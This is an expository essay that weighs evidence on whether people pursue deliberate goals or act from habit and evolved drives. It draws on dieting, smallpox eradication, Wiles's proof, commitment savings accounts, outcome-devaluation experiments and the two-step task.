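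On average, the milkshake made no significant difference. Stimulant drugs reduce the signal by about 10 to 20 percent, so an effect of that size would have been hard to miss. The people whose signal did fall rated the milkshake more pleasant (73 out of 100, against 48 for the others) and wanted more of it. They may also have eaten slightly more biscuits at a buffet on another day. But the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, and such patterns can turn up by chance.

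Avena, Gold and Gearhardt (2025) replied in *Missed signals* that this kind of scan may not capture how addictive a food is. A small pilot study by Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023), *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*, had found a dopamine response. The milkshake team also accept that their scans can miss small changes. Cigarettes are addictive, yet nicotine reduces the signal by only about 5 percent, and some studies have detected no effect. The participants also had no history of addiction or disordered eating, so they were not the people most likely to respond strongly.

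The milkshake study is good evidence that ordinary people don't get a cocaine-like surge of dopamine from dessert, but it doesn't settle whether food can be addictive. The researchers, quoted in AuntMinnie's *What's your brain like on a vanilla milkshake*, say that their results call the supposed mechanism into question but don't imply that such foods aren't addictive. Addiction is better defined by behaviour, especially by whether people keep doing something they have seriously tried to stop. Some people do eat like this, but it is unclear how many, since a questionnaire can't easily distinguish someone who has lost control from someone who feels guilty about enjoying chocolate.

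### Acting against an appetite

Millions of people try to eat less than they have an appetite for. A man on a diet who leaves half of a meal he is enjoying, because he wants to weigh less in June, is acting on a represented outcome despite a strong cue to keep eating. But he has to do it again at the next meal, and people who lose weight by dieting usually regain much of it within a few years. Resisting food may also become harder as he loses weight, because hunger tends to increase and the body tends to burn less energy. IFT's *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research* mentions Hall's study of contestants from *The Biggest Loser*, a television weight-loss competition, which helped to document how the body counteracts weight loss long after a drastic diet ends.

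A dieter who regains weight may still have had a real goal. He may have pursued it in most of his decisions but eaten enough extra in the others to undo the effect. Or he may have decided that being thinner was no longer worth feeling hungry every day. We can't tell from his weight alone whether a drive defeated his plan or he sensibly revised it.

People can also make the task easier, for example by not keeping biscuits in the house. Drugs such as semaglutide change the appetite itself. They imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after meals and that helps people feel full. In the main trials, people who took semaglutide typically lost more than a tenth of their body weight in a little over a year, far more than those who took a placebo. Many users say they think about food much less.

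When people stop taking the drug, their appetite returns. In a follow-up to one of these trials, they regained most of the lost weight within a year, though presumably most of them still wanted to be thinner. This suggests that, over thousands of meals, the strength of an appetite affects weight more than the wish to control it. But taking the drug also involves planning. A woman who injects herself every week has recognised that her hunger will keep leading her to eat more than she intends, and she has found a way to weaken it. No cue in the ancestral environment could have triggered an injection to reduce hunger.

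### Two ways to see a diet drink

Sucralose is an intensely sweet artificial sweetener that provides practically no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to show how a drive can lose its purpose, because the sweetness no longer comes with energy. Drinking diet cola is similar in this respect to the beetles' attraction to beer bottles.

The anonymous *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* takes almost the opposite view. In rich countries, the reviewer argues, the taste for sweetness leads people to overeat, and obesity harms their health and fertility. Sucralose is a "patch" that brings behaviour closer to what helped our ancestors reproduce. The reviewer adds that nobody is starving or failing to have children because they can't stop eating sweetener.

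It is uncertain whether replacing sugar with sweeteners helps people control their weight. In trials, people who switch from sugary drinks to diet drinks tend to lose a little weight, but most of these trials are short. In 2023 the World Health Organization advised against relying on sweeteners to control weight, partly because people who use them for years tend to be heavier. That may be because people who are already gaining weight are more likely to choose diet drinks.

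The two readings don't really conflict, because one is about taste and the other is about the decision to buy the drink. Sucralose triggers the sense of sweetness just as sugar does, and knowing that it contains no energy doesn't make it taste less sweet. But that knowledge is why the buyer chose it over sugar. The reviewer also doesn't need to mention "evolution's goals", since people drink diet cola to please themselves and few are thinking about their fertility.

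A person who chooses diet cola seems to care about both health and taste, since she could drink water if she cared only about health, or ordinary cola if she cared only about taste. If she learned that the sweetener did nothing for her weight, she might go back to ordinary cola, switch to water, or keep buying diet cola because she had come to prefer it.

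## How do people pursue deliberate goals by means no ancestor had?

Someone who buys diet cola is using what she knows to satisfy an appetite. People also pursue aims that don't come directly from any evolved appetite, such as ending a disease on another continent or proving a theorem about whole numbers. Projects like these are the best evidence that people can represent an outcome and work towards it, because they last for years, use new methods, and sometimes require people to give up a method they have spent years practising.

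### The end of smallpox

In 1959 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), resolved to eradicate smallpox. Progress was slow, and the WHO began a more intensive programme in 1967. The aim was realistic because, as *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* explains, the virus infects only humans, patients are easy to recognise, and a single dose of vaccine protects people for a long time.

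The first plan was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of each country's population. This worked in some places, but *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* describes how it failed in others. In Central Java, a 1969 survey found that more than 95 percent of 23 million people had been vaccinated, yet the region recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among people the vaccinators had missed. The unvaccinated were probably clustered, so the virus could still spread among them. The WHO's expert committee responded by asking for 100 percent coverage. To achieve high coverage figures, vaccinators repeatedly vaccinated groups who were easy to reach, such as schoolchildren.

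The number of vaccinations had become a poor proxy for progress against the disease. Infections used to fall as vaccinations rose, but vaccinating the same child three times did not protect the people who had been missed. If the programme had only been following a routine, it would have kept counting vaccinations.

An alternative arose partly from a vaccine shortage. In December 1966 the American epidemiologist William Foege was working in eastern Nigeria when a missionary asked him to look at some possible smallpox cases. According to Emory University's *The smallpox chronicles*, he travelled seven miles off-road on a motorised bicycle, confirmed the disease, and then learned that he would get no more vaccine than the little he had. The Lasker Foundation's *William Foege* describes how he worked out where people in the early stages of infection might travel, and vaccinated there. His team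 contained the outbreak within two weeks by vaccinating 7 to 8 percent of the population.

This grew into a strategy called surveillance and containment, in which searchers looked for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated their contacts. Lane explains that smallpox usually spread only through prolonged face-to-face contact, so outbreaks grew slowly and contacts were easy to find. *Smallpox eradication in West and Central Africa* (Foege, Millar and Henderson, 1998) reports that the last cases in the region's 20 countries occurred in May 1970, much sooner than anyone had expected. Henderson, who directed the WHO programme, argued in Healio (2013) against giving containment all the credit, because many countries had already eliminated smallpox before 1967. Either way, the programme kept its aim and changed its method because of what people had learned.

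The biggest obstacle in India, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, was convincing national and state health authorities that containment worked better than mass vaccination. Searchers there went from village to village and found thousands of unrecorded outbreaks. At one point, India had more than 150,000 field-workers looking for the disease. The last naturally acquired case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

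The programme then had to confirm that the disease was gone. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* describes how health workers collected tens of thousands of specimens from people with fever and a rash and offered well-publicised rewards to anyone who reported a confirmed case. The WHO declared smallpox eradicated on 8 May 1980.

### Whose goal was it?

Few people, if any, worked on smallpox eradication all the way from the 1959 resolution to the 1980 declaration, so much of the persistence came from institutions. The aim was written down, governments paid the staff, and every three weeks an international report tracked progress and recommended changes in strategy. The programme could continue when a doctor lost interest and left, so its length is not evidence that any one person kept the same goal for twenty years. But at least some of the people involved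 must have understood the aim, because nobody could have designed containment without thinking about how to stop the virus from spreading.

A rival explanation is that curiosity, ambition and professional habit kept people working, and that the end of smallpox mattered little to them. The two explanations predict different behaviour when giving more vaccinations is not the best way to end smallpox. Someone who wanted credit for vaccinations would keep returning to the school, while someone who wanted to end smallpox would leave it to search for cases. Both behaviours occurred, so the programme probably included people with each motive.

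It is harder to distinguish someone who wanted smallpox to end from someone who wanted to be famous for ending it. The rewards for reporting cases help a little, because the programme was paying people to prove it wrong. But a hidden outbreak would have spread and come to light eventually, so even an official who only wanted fame had good reason to look for one. A better test would be an outbreak that an official could either report, with some damage to their reputation, or quietly leave for a successor to deal with. Hiding it would only show that the official had a different goal, though, because someone who plans for ten years to become famous is also pursuing an explicit goal.

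### A proof with a gap in it

The mathematician Andrew Wiles is a better test of individual persistence, because he did most of his work alone. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed in about 1637 to have a proof, but nobody found it. Wiles came across the problem as a boy. He later set it aside and specialised in elliptic curves, which are given by a certain kind of cubic equation.

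In the 1980s other mathematicians connected the two subjects. If Fermat's equation had a solution, the numbers in that solution would define a very strange elliptic curve. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that this curve could not be *modular*, which roughly means that it could not correspond to one of a family of highly symmetrical functions. But according to a conjecture from the 1950s, all elliptic curves are modular. If the conjecture was true, the strange curve could not exist, and neither could the solution that produced it. Anyone who proved the conjecture, even just for the class of curves that included the strange one, would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

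When Wiles heard about Ribet's result, he gave up his other research and worked on the conjecture for more than six years, almost entirely in secret. He published older work in small pieces so that his colleagues would not wonder what he was doing. In June 1993 he announced a proof in a lecture in Cambridge, but by September it was clear that one step did not work. He spent the next year trying to repair it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor. On 19 September 1994, when he was close to giving up, he saw that an approach he had abandoned years earlier would fill the gap. The corrected proof appeared in 1995.

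Wiles would hardly have succeeded without curiosity, ambition and training. A defender of the heuristic model could go further and say that each day's puzzle held his attention and nothing in his mind needed to represent the theorem. We can test this by looking at whether his choice of puzzle depended on where it led. The conjecture had been available for decades and was just as interesting mathematically before Ribet's result as after it. Wiles took it up when he learned that proving it would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem. This is like the test of changed consequences in reverse, since he started to act when he learned that the act would now produce the outcome.

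The timing doesn't rule out ambition, because Ribet's result also made the conjecture a route to fame. To tell the two motives apart, we would need to know whether Wiles would have continued if he could only have published anonymously, or if someone else had found a proof first. He didn't circulate the flawed manuscript widely while he tried to fix it, although other experts might have fixed it sooner. This suggests that he wanted to prove the theorem himself rather than just see it proved.

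### How an intention settles later choices

The goal of proving Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't specify what to do on a given day. A long project needs *subgoals*, outcomes that someone pursues because they lead to a further one. Wiles's main subgoal was to prove the conjecture for one class of curves, and he had other subgoals beneath that. A planner should drop a subgoal when it stops serving the larger goal. The vaccinators who returned to the same schoolchildren kept pursuing their subgoal after it had stopped serving the larger goal.

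The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the best-known account of how people hold such plans together, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that an intention differs from even a strong desire because someone who forms an intention treats the question of what to do as settled. Suppose a nurse wants to train as a midwife and also wants to spend next year abroad with her sister. She can't do both, but she can want both and go on weighing them. Once she decides to train, she works out how to pay the fees and turns down a job whose shifts would clash with the classes. She doesn't reopen the decision whenever her sister sends a photograph of the beach, although she would if the college closed.

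Bratman thought people need intentions because they have limited time to think, and because others need to know what they will do. Most plans are incomplete at first. The nurse can decide to train without knowing where she will live, and fill in that detail when she has to. Prestwich (2015) gives a similar account from psychology, in which forming an intention ends deliberation about a behaviour and sets how much time and effort the person will spend on it.

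On this view, a person with an explicit goal will often behave as though she had none. The nurse goes to class on a wet Tuesday without weighing the benefits, much as she would if her alarm clock triggered a habit. The difference appears only when something important changes, and even then a settled plan can make people slow to respond. The Indian officials who resisted containment may have been following a routine, or they may have had a settled plan and needed strong reasons to reopen it.

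### How often do intentions lead to action?

The eradication of smallpox and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem are famous partly because they succeeded. The WHO also began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and abandoned it in 1969. Mathematicians had failed to prove Fermat's claim for more than three centuries, and histories leave out the many people who planned to learn Greek and gave up early. One clear success is enough to show that people *can* pursue an explicit goal for years, but we can't tell from famous successes how often people manage it, and looking only at them makes planning seem more effective than it is. To find out how far deliberate aims govern ordinary behaviour, we need studies of people who weren't selected for their success.

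Psychologists have asked many thousands of people what they intend to do and then checked what they did. Paschal Sheeran's 2002 review of 422 studies, which Prestwich describes, found that intentions accounted for 28 percent of the variation in behaviour, a correlation of about 0.53, which is high for psychology. But some of this correlation may come from habit, because a woman who runs every week will both say that she intends to run and go running.

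Experiments can test how much intentions affect behaviour by changing people's intentions. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something. Compared with no treatment, the treatments strengthened intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 percent of untreated people, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64 percent of them.

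This is good evidence that intentions affect behaviour, although some treatments may also have changed behaviour in other ways, for example by making people more confident. It also shows that behaviour falls well short of intentions. The shortfall doesn't measure how much heuristics control us, because a perfect planner would also fall short if she caught flu, lost her job or found a better use for her evenings. But people often fail to do things they still intend to do and easily could. For instance, only about half of those who intend to exercise do so.

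### Turning a plan into a trigger

One way to narrow this gap is an *if-then plan*, also called an implementation intention, which links a particular cue to a particular action. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) gives the example of someone who plans to buy a salad if she feels hungry in the office. Making such a plan is supposed to create a link in memory that works like a habit. Laboratory experiments support this. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) reviews evidence that people notice the cue more easily after making the plan, and then act quickly and with little conscious thought.

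The person therefore uses an explicit goal to give herself a new heuristic. She chose both the cue and the response because of an outcome she had in mind, though an observer who saw only her trips to the shop might think she was acting simply out of habit. This is one way a mind could combine the two models, with some of its triggers serving a goal the person represented when she set them up.

If-then plans help, but less than researchers once thought. A 2006 synthesis of 94 tests found an average effect of 0.65, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests and found an average effect of 0.36 overall and 0.27 for behaviour. One correction for biases such as journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the overall figure to 0.15. Plans worked better when people were highly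 motivated, rehearsed the plan and put it in a clear if-then form. In children, Breitwieser and Reinelt found an average effect of 0.31 on a nearly identical scale, with stronger effects at younger ages.

The effects of planning in everyday life vary widely. The Behavioral Scientist describes an English study of 114 women, nearly all of whom already wanted to attend cervical screening. Of those who planned when, where and how to make an appointment, 92 percent attended, compared with 69 percent of the others. In a larger study of 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania, turnout was 43.8 percent among voters assigned to receive a phone call prompting them to plan how they would vote, and 42.9 percent among those assigned no call, though the callers failed to reach many of the voters on their list. Melum and Martiny-Huenger found that people who made if-then plans reported eating about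 a quarter of a portion more fruit and vegetables a day.

### Locking the money away

A person can also deal with a future temptation by making it harder to give in. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested this by offering 710 clients of a rural bank in the Philippines an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one and differed only in the restriction. Even so, 202 people (28.4 percent) opened one. Most of them also paid a small fee for a money box that only the bank could unlock.

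The heuristic model does not easily explain this. If the strongest cue at each moment decides what people do, they have no reason to restrict their own later choices. The researchers had also asked clients whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or a larger sum in a month, and then whether they would prefer 200 pesos in six months or the same larger sum in seven. More than a quarter were less patient in the first choice than in the second. Women who answered this way were more likely to open the account, which suggests that they expected to be tempted and wanted protection. The pattern among men was similar but not statistically significant.

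After a year, the savings of people who had been offered the account had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than those of a control group. This was 81 percent of their average starting balance, but the estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10 percent level. The bank's marketers had also visited a third group and encouraged them to save in the same way, but without offering the account. Compared with this group, people offered the account did not increase their savings by significantly more on average, but they were about 6 percentage points more likely to have increased them at all.

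Half of the new accounts never received a second deposit. The restriction stopped people from withdrawing money, but they still had to keep depositing money they could have spent on something else. Some may have opened the account only to please the visitor. Others may have meant to save but not done so, another example of the intention-behaviour gap. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that a client can know herself well enough to want a commitment without foreseeing that she won't use it.

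### Refusing food and sex

Monks and nuns who keep a vow of celibacy resist a powerful drive for life, far longer than a dieter does. Their example is limited evidence of how well people can resist it, because people with little interest in sex may be more likely to take the vow, and many of those who find it too hard break it or leave. Monasteries also make celibacy easier by separating men from women and filling the day with work and prayer. Like keeping biscuits out of the house, this takes planning, but it works mostly by removing cues, so people don't have to overcome the drive every time. Observing monks who lose their faith would help show why they are celibate. If celibacy is a means to a religious end, such a monk should reconsider it, whereas habit or fear of disapproval might keep him celibate anyway.

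Hunger strikers can't avoid the drive in this way, because prison staff often leave food beside them. In 1980, Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland refused food to demand that the British government stop treating them as ordinary criminals. They ended the strike that December, when one of them was close to death and they believed the government was about to make concessions. The concessions did not satisfy them, and in March 1981 prisoners began a second strike, in which ten men died.

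The prisoners stopped their hunger strike in December 1980, when they thought it had worked, and started again when they found that it hadn't. This is hard to explain unless they were trying to bring about a particular outcome. Anger and loyalty to friends surely helped them refuse each meal, and a defender of the heuristic model could say that these feelings were stronger than hunger, but the prisoners still had them when they stopped. However, they were acting as an organised group, and some may have been following their leaders.

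The Indian activist Irom Sharmila stopped eating in November 2000 to demand the repeal of a law that gave soldiers sweeping powers in her home state of Manipur. She kept up her protest mostly alone. The authorities kept her alive for almost sixteen years by feeding her through a tube in her nose, which would have relieved some of her hunger. In 2016, with the law still in force, she decided that fasting would not change it and began to eat again so that she could run for office and try to repeal it. She ran the following year and received 90 votes.

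## What do experiments that separate habit from goal find?

Irom Sharmila gave up her fast when she concluded that it would not change the law, but we have only her account of why she stopped. Experimenters can test for this kind of adjustment directly by changing what an action is worth to a person or animal.

### Making a reward unwanted

A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants food and knows that pressing will produce it, or only because pressing in that box has produced food before. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson distinguished between these possibilities using a method called *outcome devaluation*.

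A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then let it eat pellets without pressing, and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After a few rounds of this, the rat no longer wants the pellets. Finally, they put it back with the lever and count how often it presses.

The lever delivers no pellets during this last test. If it did, the rat could learn during the test that pressing brings something unpleasant, and even a pure habit would fade. Without pellets, the sickness can reduce pressing only if the rat combines two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. A habit in this sense is a link between a situation and a movement, and it contains no information about pellets.

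The review *Investigating habits* reports that moderately trained rats press a lever less after they learn to dislike the food it delivers. Adams and Dickinson also gave their rats a second food that arrived whether or not they pressed. Learning to dislike this second food reduced pressing by a smaller amount, so the rats weren't pressing less just because they felt ill. They seem to have represented the food they worked for and pressed in order to get it.

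Rats with much longer training keep pressing for food they no longer want. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual explanation, that one brain system controls goal-directed actions, another controls habits, and repetition gradually shifts control from the first to the second. Brain damage in rats can disrupt one kind of control and spare the other, depending on where the damage is. But long training doesn't always produce a habit. Rats that could choose between two actions during training remained goal-directed even after extensive practice.

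### Can three days of practice create a human habit?

People with moderate training behave much like the rats. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment in which people learned two actions that each earned a different food, then ate one food until they wanted no more of it. They then chose the action for that food less often, even though the test delivered no food.

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty tested whether longer training would make people as inflexible as the overtrained rats. People lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons for M&Ms or corn chips, while an abstract image showed which snack was on offer. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and went back to the buttons. The three-day group was more inclined than the one-day group to keep pressing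 for that snack.

For years this was the only experiment in which more practice had produced stronger habits in people. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect five times between 2011 and 2016 and failed each time.

| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training | How the outcome changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
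| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Researchers removed one earpiece |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost people points |
| Press a button for snacks (New York) | 64 | One day | Three days | People ate as much as they wanted of one snack |
| Press a button for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | One day | Three days | People ate as much as they wanted of one snack |

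People were very good at stopping an action once it became pointless. In the shock experiment, their response rate fell by 74 percentage points for the disconnected wrist and only 2 points for the other. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of practice, but the people with the most practice adjusted about as well as those with the least.

The snack experiments repeated the 2009 study. In New York, the three-day group pressed about 8,600 times during training and the one-day group about 1,900, yet both reduced their pressing for the unwanted snack by a similar amount. In Amsterdam, de Wit and colleagues added a faster test that gave people less than a second to respond. On average, people pressed about 22 times out of 27 for the snack they wanted and fewer than 3 out of 27 for the other.

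If Tricomi's effect was as large as reported, a sample of sixteen people should usually have been enough to detect it. The repeats tested many more people and didn't find it, so the true effect is probably smaller or depends on some detail of the procedure. That detail could be the instructions. De Wit and colleagues told people every day that they needn't keep pressing for a snack they didn't want. In the original study, people heard this only on the first day, which for the one-day group was also the day of the test. The three-day group may have forgotten that they were allowed to stop. The noise and stress of the scanner may also have made it harder to think about what the buttons were for.

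Three days may also be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average, with a range from 18 to 254.

### Newer attempts, and a problem with the test

Some later experiments have succeeded in inducing habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, from 2023, used a phone game that people could practise during their ordinary lives. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. But the people who engaged most with the game were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had practised more and won more rewards. This is hard to explain if habits come from repetition alone.

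*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports an experiment that produced inflexible responses in about an hour. The researchers had to exclude around half the participants in one version and 30 percent in another, partly because some used strategies that defeated the purpose of the task. They haven't yet checked whether people who respond inflexibly in the task have stronger habits in daily life.

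Even when someone does keep working for a devalued reward, habit may not be the reason. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who don't devalue an outcome thoroughly enough can mistake a goal-directed action for a habit. In de Wit's New York experiment, people on average said they wanted the devalued snack much less, but one person had eaten only about two grams of it. Someone who still wants a few more M&Ms has a reason to press the button. Pressing also took almost no effort, so a bored participant might have pressed just in case. De Wit and colleagues found that both groups still pressed somewhat for unwanted snacks, which could be due to habit, remaining appetite or boredom.

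The test has a deeper problem, which is that it identifies a habit by the absence of goal-directed control. A person may persist because the habit is strong or because their planning is weak. For instance, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding after devaluation, which researchers first took as a sign of unusually strong habits. But in one study their errors were related to how well they knew which action led to which outcome, not to how well they had learned which response went with which signal. This fits weak planning better than strong habits.

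### Stale popcorn

Habits people bring to an experiment have had years to form. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, studied people who often eat popcorn at the cinema. They gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn to eat during fifteen minutes of trailers. The popcorn was either an hour old or a week old and stale. Another 60 people ate the same popcorn in a meeting room while watching music videos.

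Everyone disliked the stale popcorn, including those who often ate popcorn at the cinema. In the cinema, people with weak popcorn habits ate 30 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale. People with strong habits ate about 63 percent of the box, and the 10-point difference between fresh and stale was not statistically significant. In the meeting room, people with equally strong habits ate 23 points less when the popcorn was stale.

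The cinema-goers kept eating even though they tasted the stale popcorn with every mouthful, whereas the rats got no pellets during the test and so had nothing to remind them that the food was bad.

In a second experiment, Neal and colleagues gave 89 cinema-goers a box with a handle that kept one hand occupied, so that half of them had to eat with their non-dominant hand. With their usual hand, people with strong habits again ate as much stale popcorn as fresh. With the other hand, they ate about 13 points less of the stale popcorn, though this result just missed statistical significance. A habit that links the cinema to a particular movement should weaken when the movement changes.

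The evidence is suggestive but not very strong. People rated their own habits with a single question, after they had eaten. A non-significant difference of 10 points doesn't prove that there was no difference. The main statistical result in each experiment became non-significant when the researchers controlled for how much people liked the popcorn. They also excluded 31 people who ate no popcorn, because those people hadn't tasted whether it was fresh. But anyone who left the popcorn because it looked or smelled stale had responded to its quality more than the people who ate it.

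Regular popcorn-eaters might also have had a goal other than taste. They were more likely than others to describe eating popcorn in abstract terms, such as "part of the movie experience", and someone who values the ritual could reasonably put up with stale popcorn. The best evidence against this explanation is the experiment in which people ate with their other hand, since switching hands doesn't make the ritual less valuable. But it does make eating more awkward, and people may tolerate less awkwardness for bad popcorn than for good.

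Neal and colleagues also review studies of people who move house, which find that people keep their old habits when their new surroundings contain the old cues, and act more on their intentions when those cues are missing. A situation that is new to a person should therefore weaken learned habits and give goals more influence. It needn't weaken an evolved drive in the same way, because the drive's cue can still be present. For example, someone who moves to another country may stop buying a pastry on the way to work, but will find that pastries taste just as sweet there.

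### The two-step task

Devaluation usually gives researchers one chance to see whether a person adjusts. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that repeats a similar test about two hundred times. It distinguishes *model-free* choice, in which a person repeats what was rewarded before, from *model-based* choice, in which the person works out what each action will lead to.

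On each trial, people choose between two symbols. Each symbol leads to one of two coloured screens 70 percent of the time and to the other 30 percent of the time. Each screen has its own two symbols, and people choose one, which may or may not pay out. The chance of a payout changes slowly for each of these four symbols, so people have to keep learning.

The important trials are those where an unlikely event leads to a reward. Of the first two options, action 1 leads to screen A 70 percent of the time and to screen B 30 percent of the time, and action 2 does the reverse. If action 1 leads to B and then to a reward, a model-free chooser becomes more likely to repeat action 1, because it was rewarded. A model-based chooser becomes more likely to switch to action 2, which is the better way to get back to B.

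Daw and colleagues tested 17 people and found signs of both. People were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward, but this depended on whether the choice had taken them to the usual screen. The researchers then fitted a formula in which the value of an action is a weighted average:

*Q*(action) = *w* × *Q*(model-based) + (1 − *w*) × *Q*(model-free)

The weight *w* is 1 for someone who chooses entirely by planning and 0 for someone who only repeats what was rewarded. Suppose that after the lucky win, the person thinks screen A is worth 0.4 and screen B is worth 0.8. The model-based value of each action is the average of these, weighted by how often the action leads to each screen:

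action 1: (0.7 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.52

action 2: (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.68

The model-free values come from past rewards. In the simplest version, the person moves an action's value part of the way towards its latest result. If both values start at 0.5 and action 1 earns a reward of 1, moving a fifth of the way raises its value to 0.6 and leaves action 2 at 0.5. Action 2's value is 0.16 higher under planning, while action 1's is 0.10 higher under past reward. Action 2 has the higher combined value when 0.16*w* is greater than 0.10(1 − *w*), so *w* must be above about 0.38.

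| *w* | Value of action 1 | Value of action 2 | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 0.29 | 0.577 | 0.552 | 1 |
| 0.39 | 0.569 | 0.570 | 2, barely |
| 0.59 | 0.553 | 0.606 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.680 | 2 |

The three middle rows use estimates of *w* from Daw and colleagues' participants. The median was 0.39, and half lay between 0.29 and 0.59. In this example, the median person would be almost indifferent, while others would clearly repeat or clearly switch. Real people are less consistent than this, so the full model makes the better action more likely but not certain. It also includes a general tendency to repeat the previous choice.

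Brain scans during the task complicated the idea of two separate systems. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds when rewards are better or worse than predicted, matched a mixture of model-free and model-based predictions. Daw and colleagues had expected it to match model-free predictions alone. People whose choices were more model-based also had more model-based activity there. The researchers suggest that the brain may store the results of planning and reuse them later without planning again. If so, behaviour that looks like simple repetition may sometimes come from earlier planning.

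### Planning with the wrong map

The weight *w* is meaningful only if people understand the task. In *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task* (preprint; final version 2020), Feher da Silva and Hare argue that many do not. Someone who plans with a mistaken idea of how the task works can appear to be partly repeating rewarded actions.

Suppose a participant thinks the destinations keep changing and each action will probably lead wherever it led last time. After her lucky visit to B, she expects action 1 to lead to B 70 percent of the time. She therefore values action 1 at 0.68 and action 2 at 0.52, and repeats action 1. She has planned her choice, but an analyst who assumes she knows the true probabilities will classify it as model-free.

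Feher da Silva and Hare tried to prevent such mistakes by turning the task into a story. In one version, people flew on a magic carpet to one of two mountains, and the instructions explained why the carpet sometimes took them to the wrong one. In another, they travelled by spaceship. The 45 participants across the two versions made mostly model-based choices, with little or no sign of model-free learning. The researchers also simulated people with wrong ideas about the task and reanalysed earlier data. In their own summary, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they report ample evidence that participants misunderstand the task.

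So the median *w* of 0.39 doesn't measure how much of human choice is habitual. Some of the other 61 percent could be planning based on a false belief, like that of the plumber who thinks sound always marks the leak. Conversely, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) showed in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* that small changes to the task can make a purely model-free chooser produce the pattern that researchers usually take as evidence of planning.

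The case for nearly pure planning is also uncertain. Researchers in Madrid later repeated the magic carpet experiment with 59 people, and reported in a preprint that they found a mixture of planning and habit again. Leaving out the few people who had misunderstood the instructions made no meaningful difference. With another 59 people, they kept each option in the same position on the screen, so each symbol always went with the same movement. The effect of past reward was slightly stronger in this group, though the statistical evidence was weak. Like the popcorn experiment with the other hand, this suggests that habits are partly tied to particular movements.

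Clear instructions seem to matter because people often don't work out the structure for themselves. *How Good Are We at Finding Optimal Solutions to Complex Problems?*, from Neuroscience News, describes a study in which about 200 people practised a similar puzzle extensively, but only a small minority became model-based. One of the researchers concluded that "humans are surprisingly poor at learning causal models from experience alone". This fits Alexander's view that people plan well partly because they can learn from what others tell them. It also means that someone who fails to plan in a new environment may lack information rather than goals.

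The two kinds of test agree only partly. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) found in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* that people who were more model-based in the two-step task were also better at stopping a response when its outcome lost value. But model-free learning didn't predict who would keep responding. In the phone-game study, it was even associated with goal-directed behaviour, although that result was exploratory. The two-step task may therefore measure planning reasonably well without measuring habit.

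### Small stakes and borrowed goals

Participants in Daw's experiment earned 20 pence for each win. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that this original task offered hardly any extra reward for being model-based, and that a newer version offers more. Someone who could plan well might decide that it wasn't worth the effort. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether the demands of people's surroundings guide which kind of control they use, and concluded that they do. A low *w* in an easy, badly paid task is therefore weak evidence of how someone would choose a career.

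These tasks are also short. The longest training in de Wit's experiments lasted three days, and each choice had its effect within seconds. We can't learn from them how people pursue an aim for years, or why people often fail to do what they intend in daily life. People also learned nearly all of these habits, in the laboratory or at the cinema. An evolved response to a cue, such as fear on a glass floor, doesn't depend on practice in the same way, so the difficulty of creating habits with a few days' training is not evidence that people have few evolved heuristics.

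A person can also pass all these tests while acting on an evolved drive, like the man who drove to a third shop for his favourite ice cream. When researchers put a rat off pellets, or let someone eat M&Ms until she wants no more, they change the appetite and check whether the action changes too.

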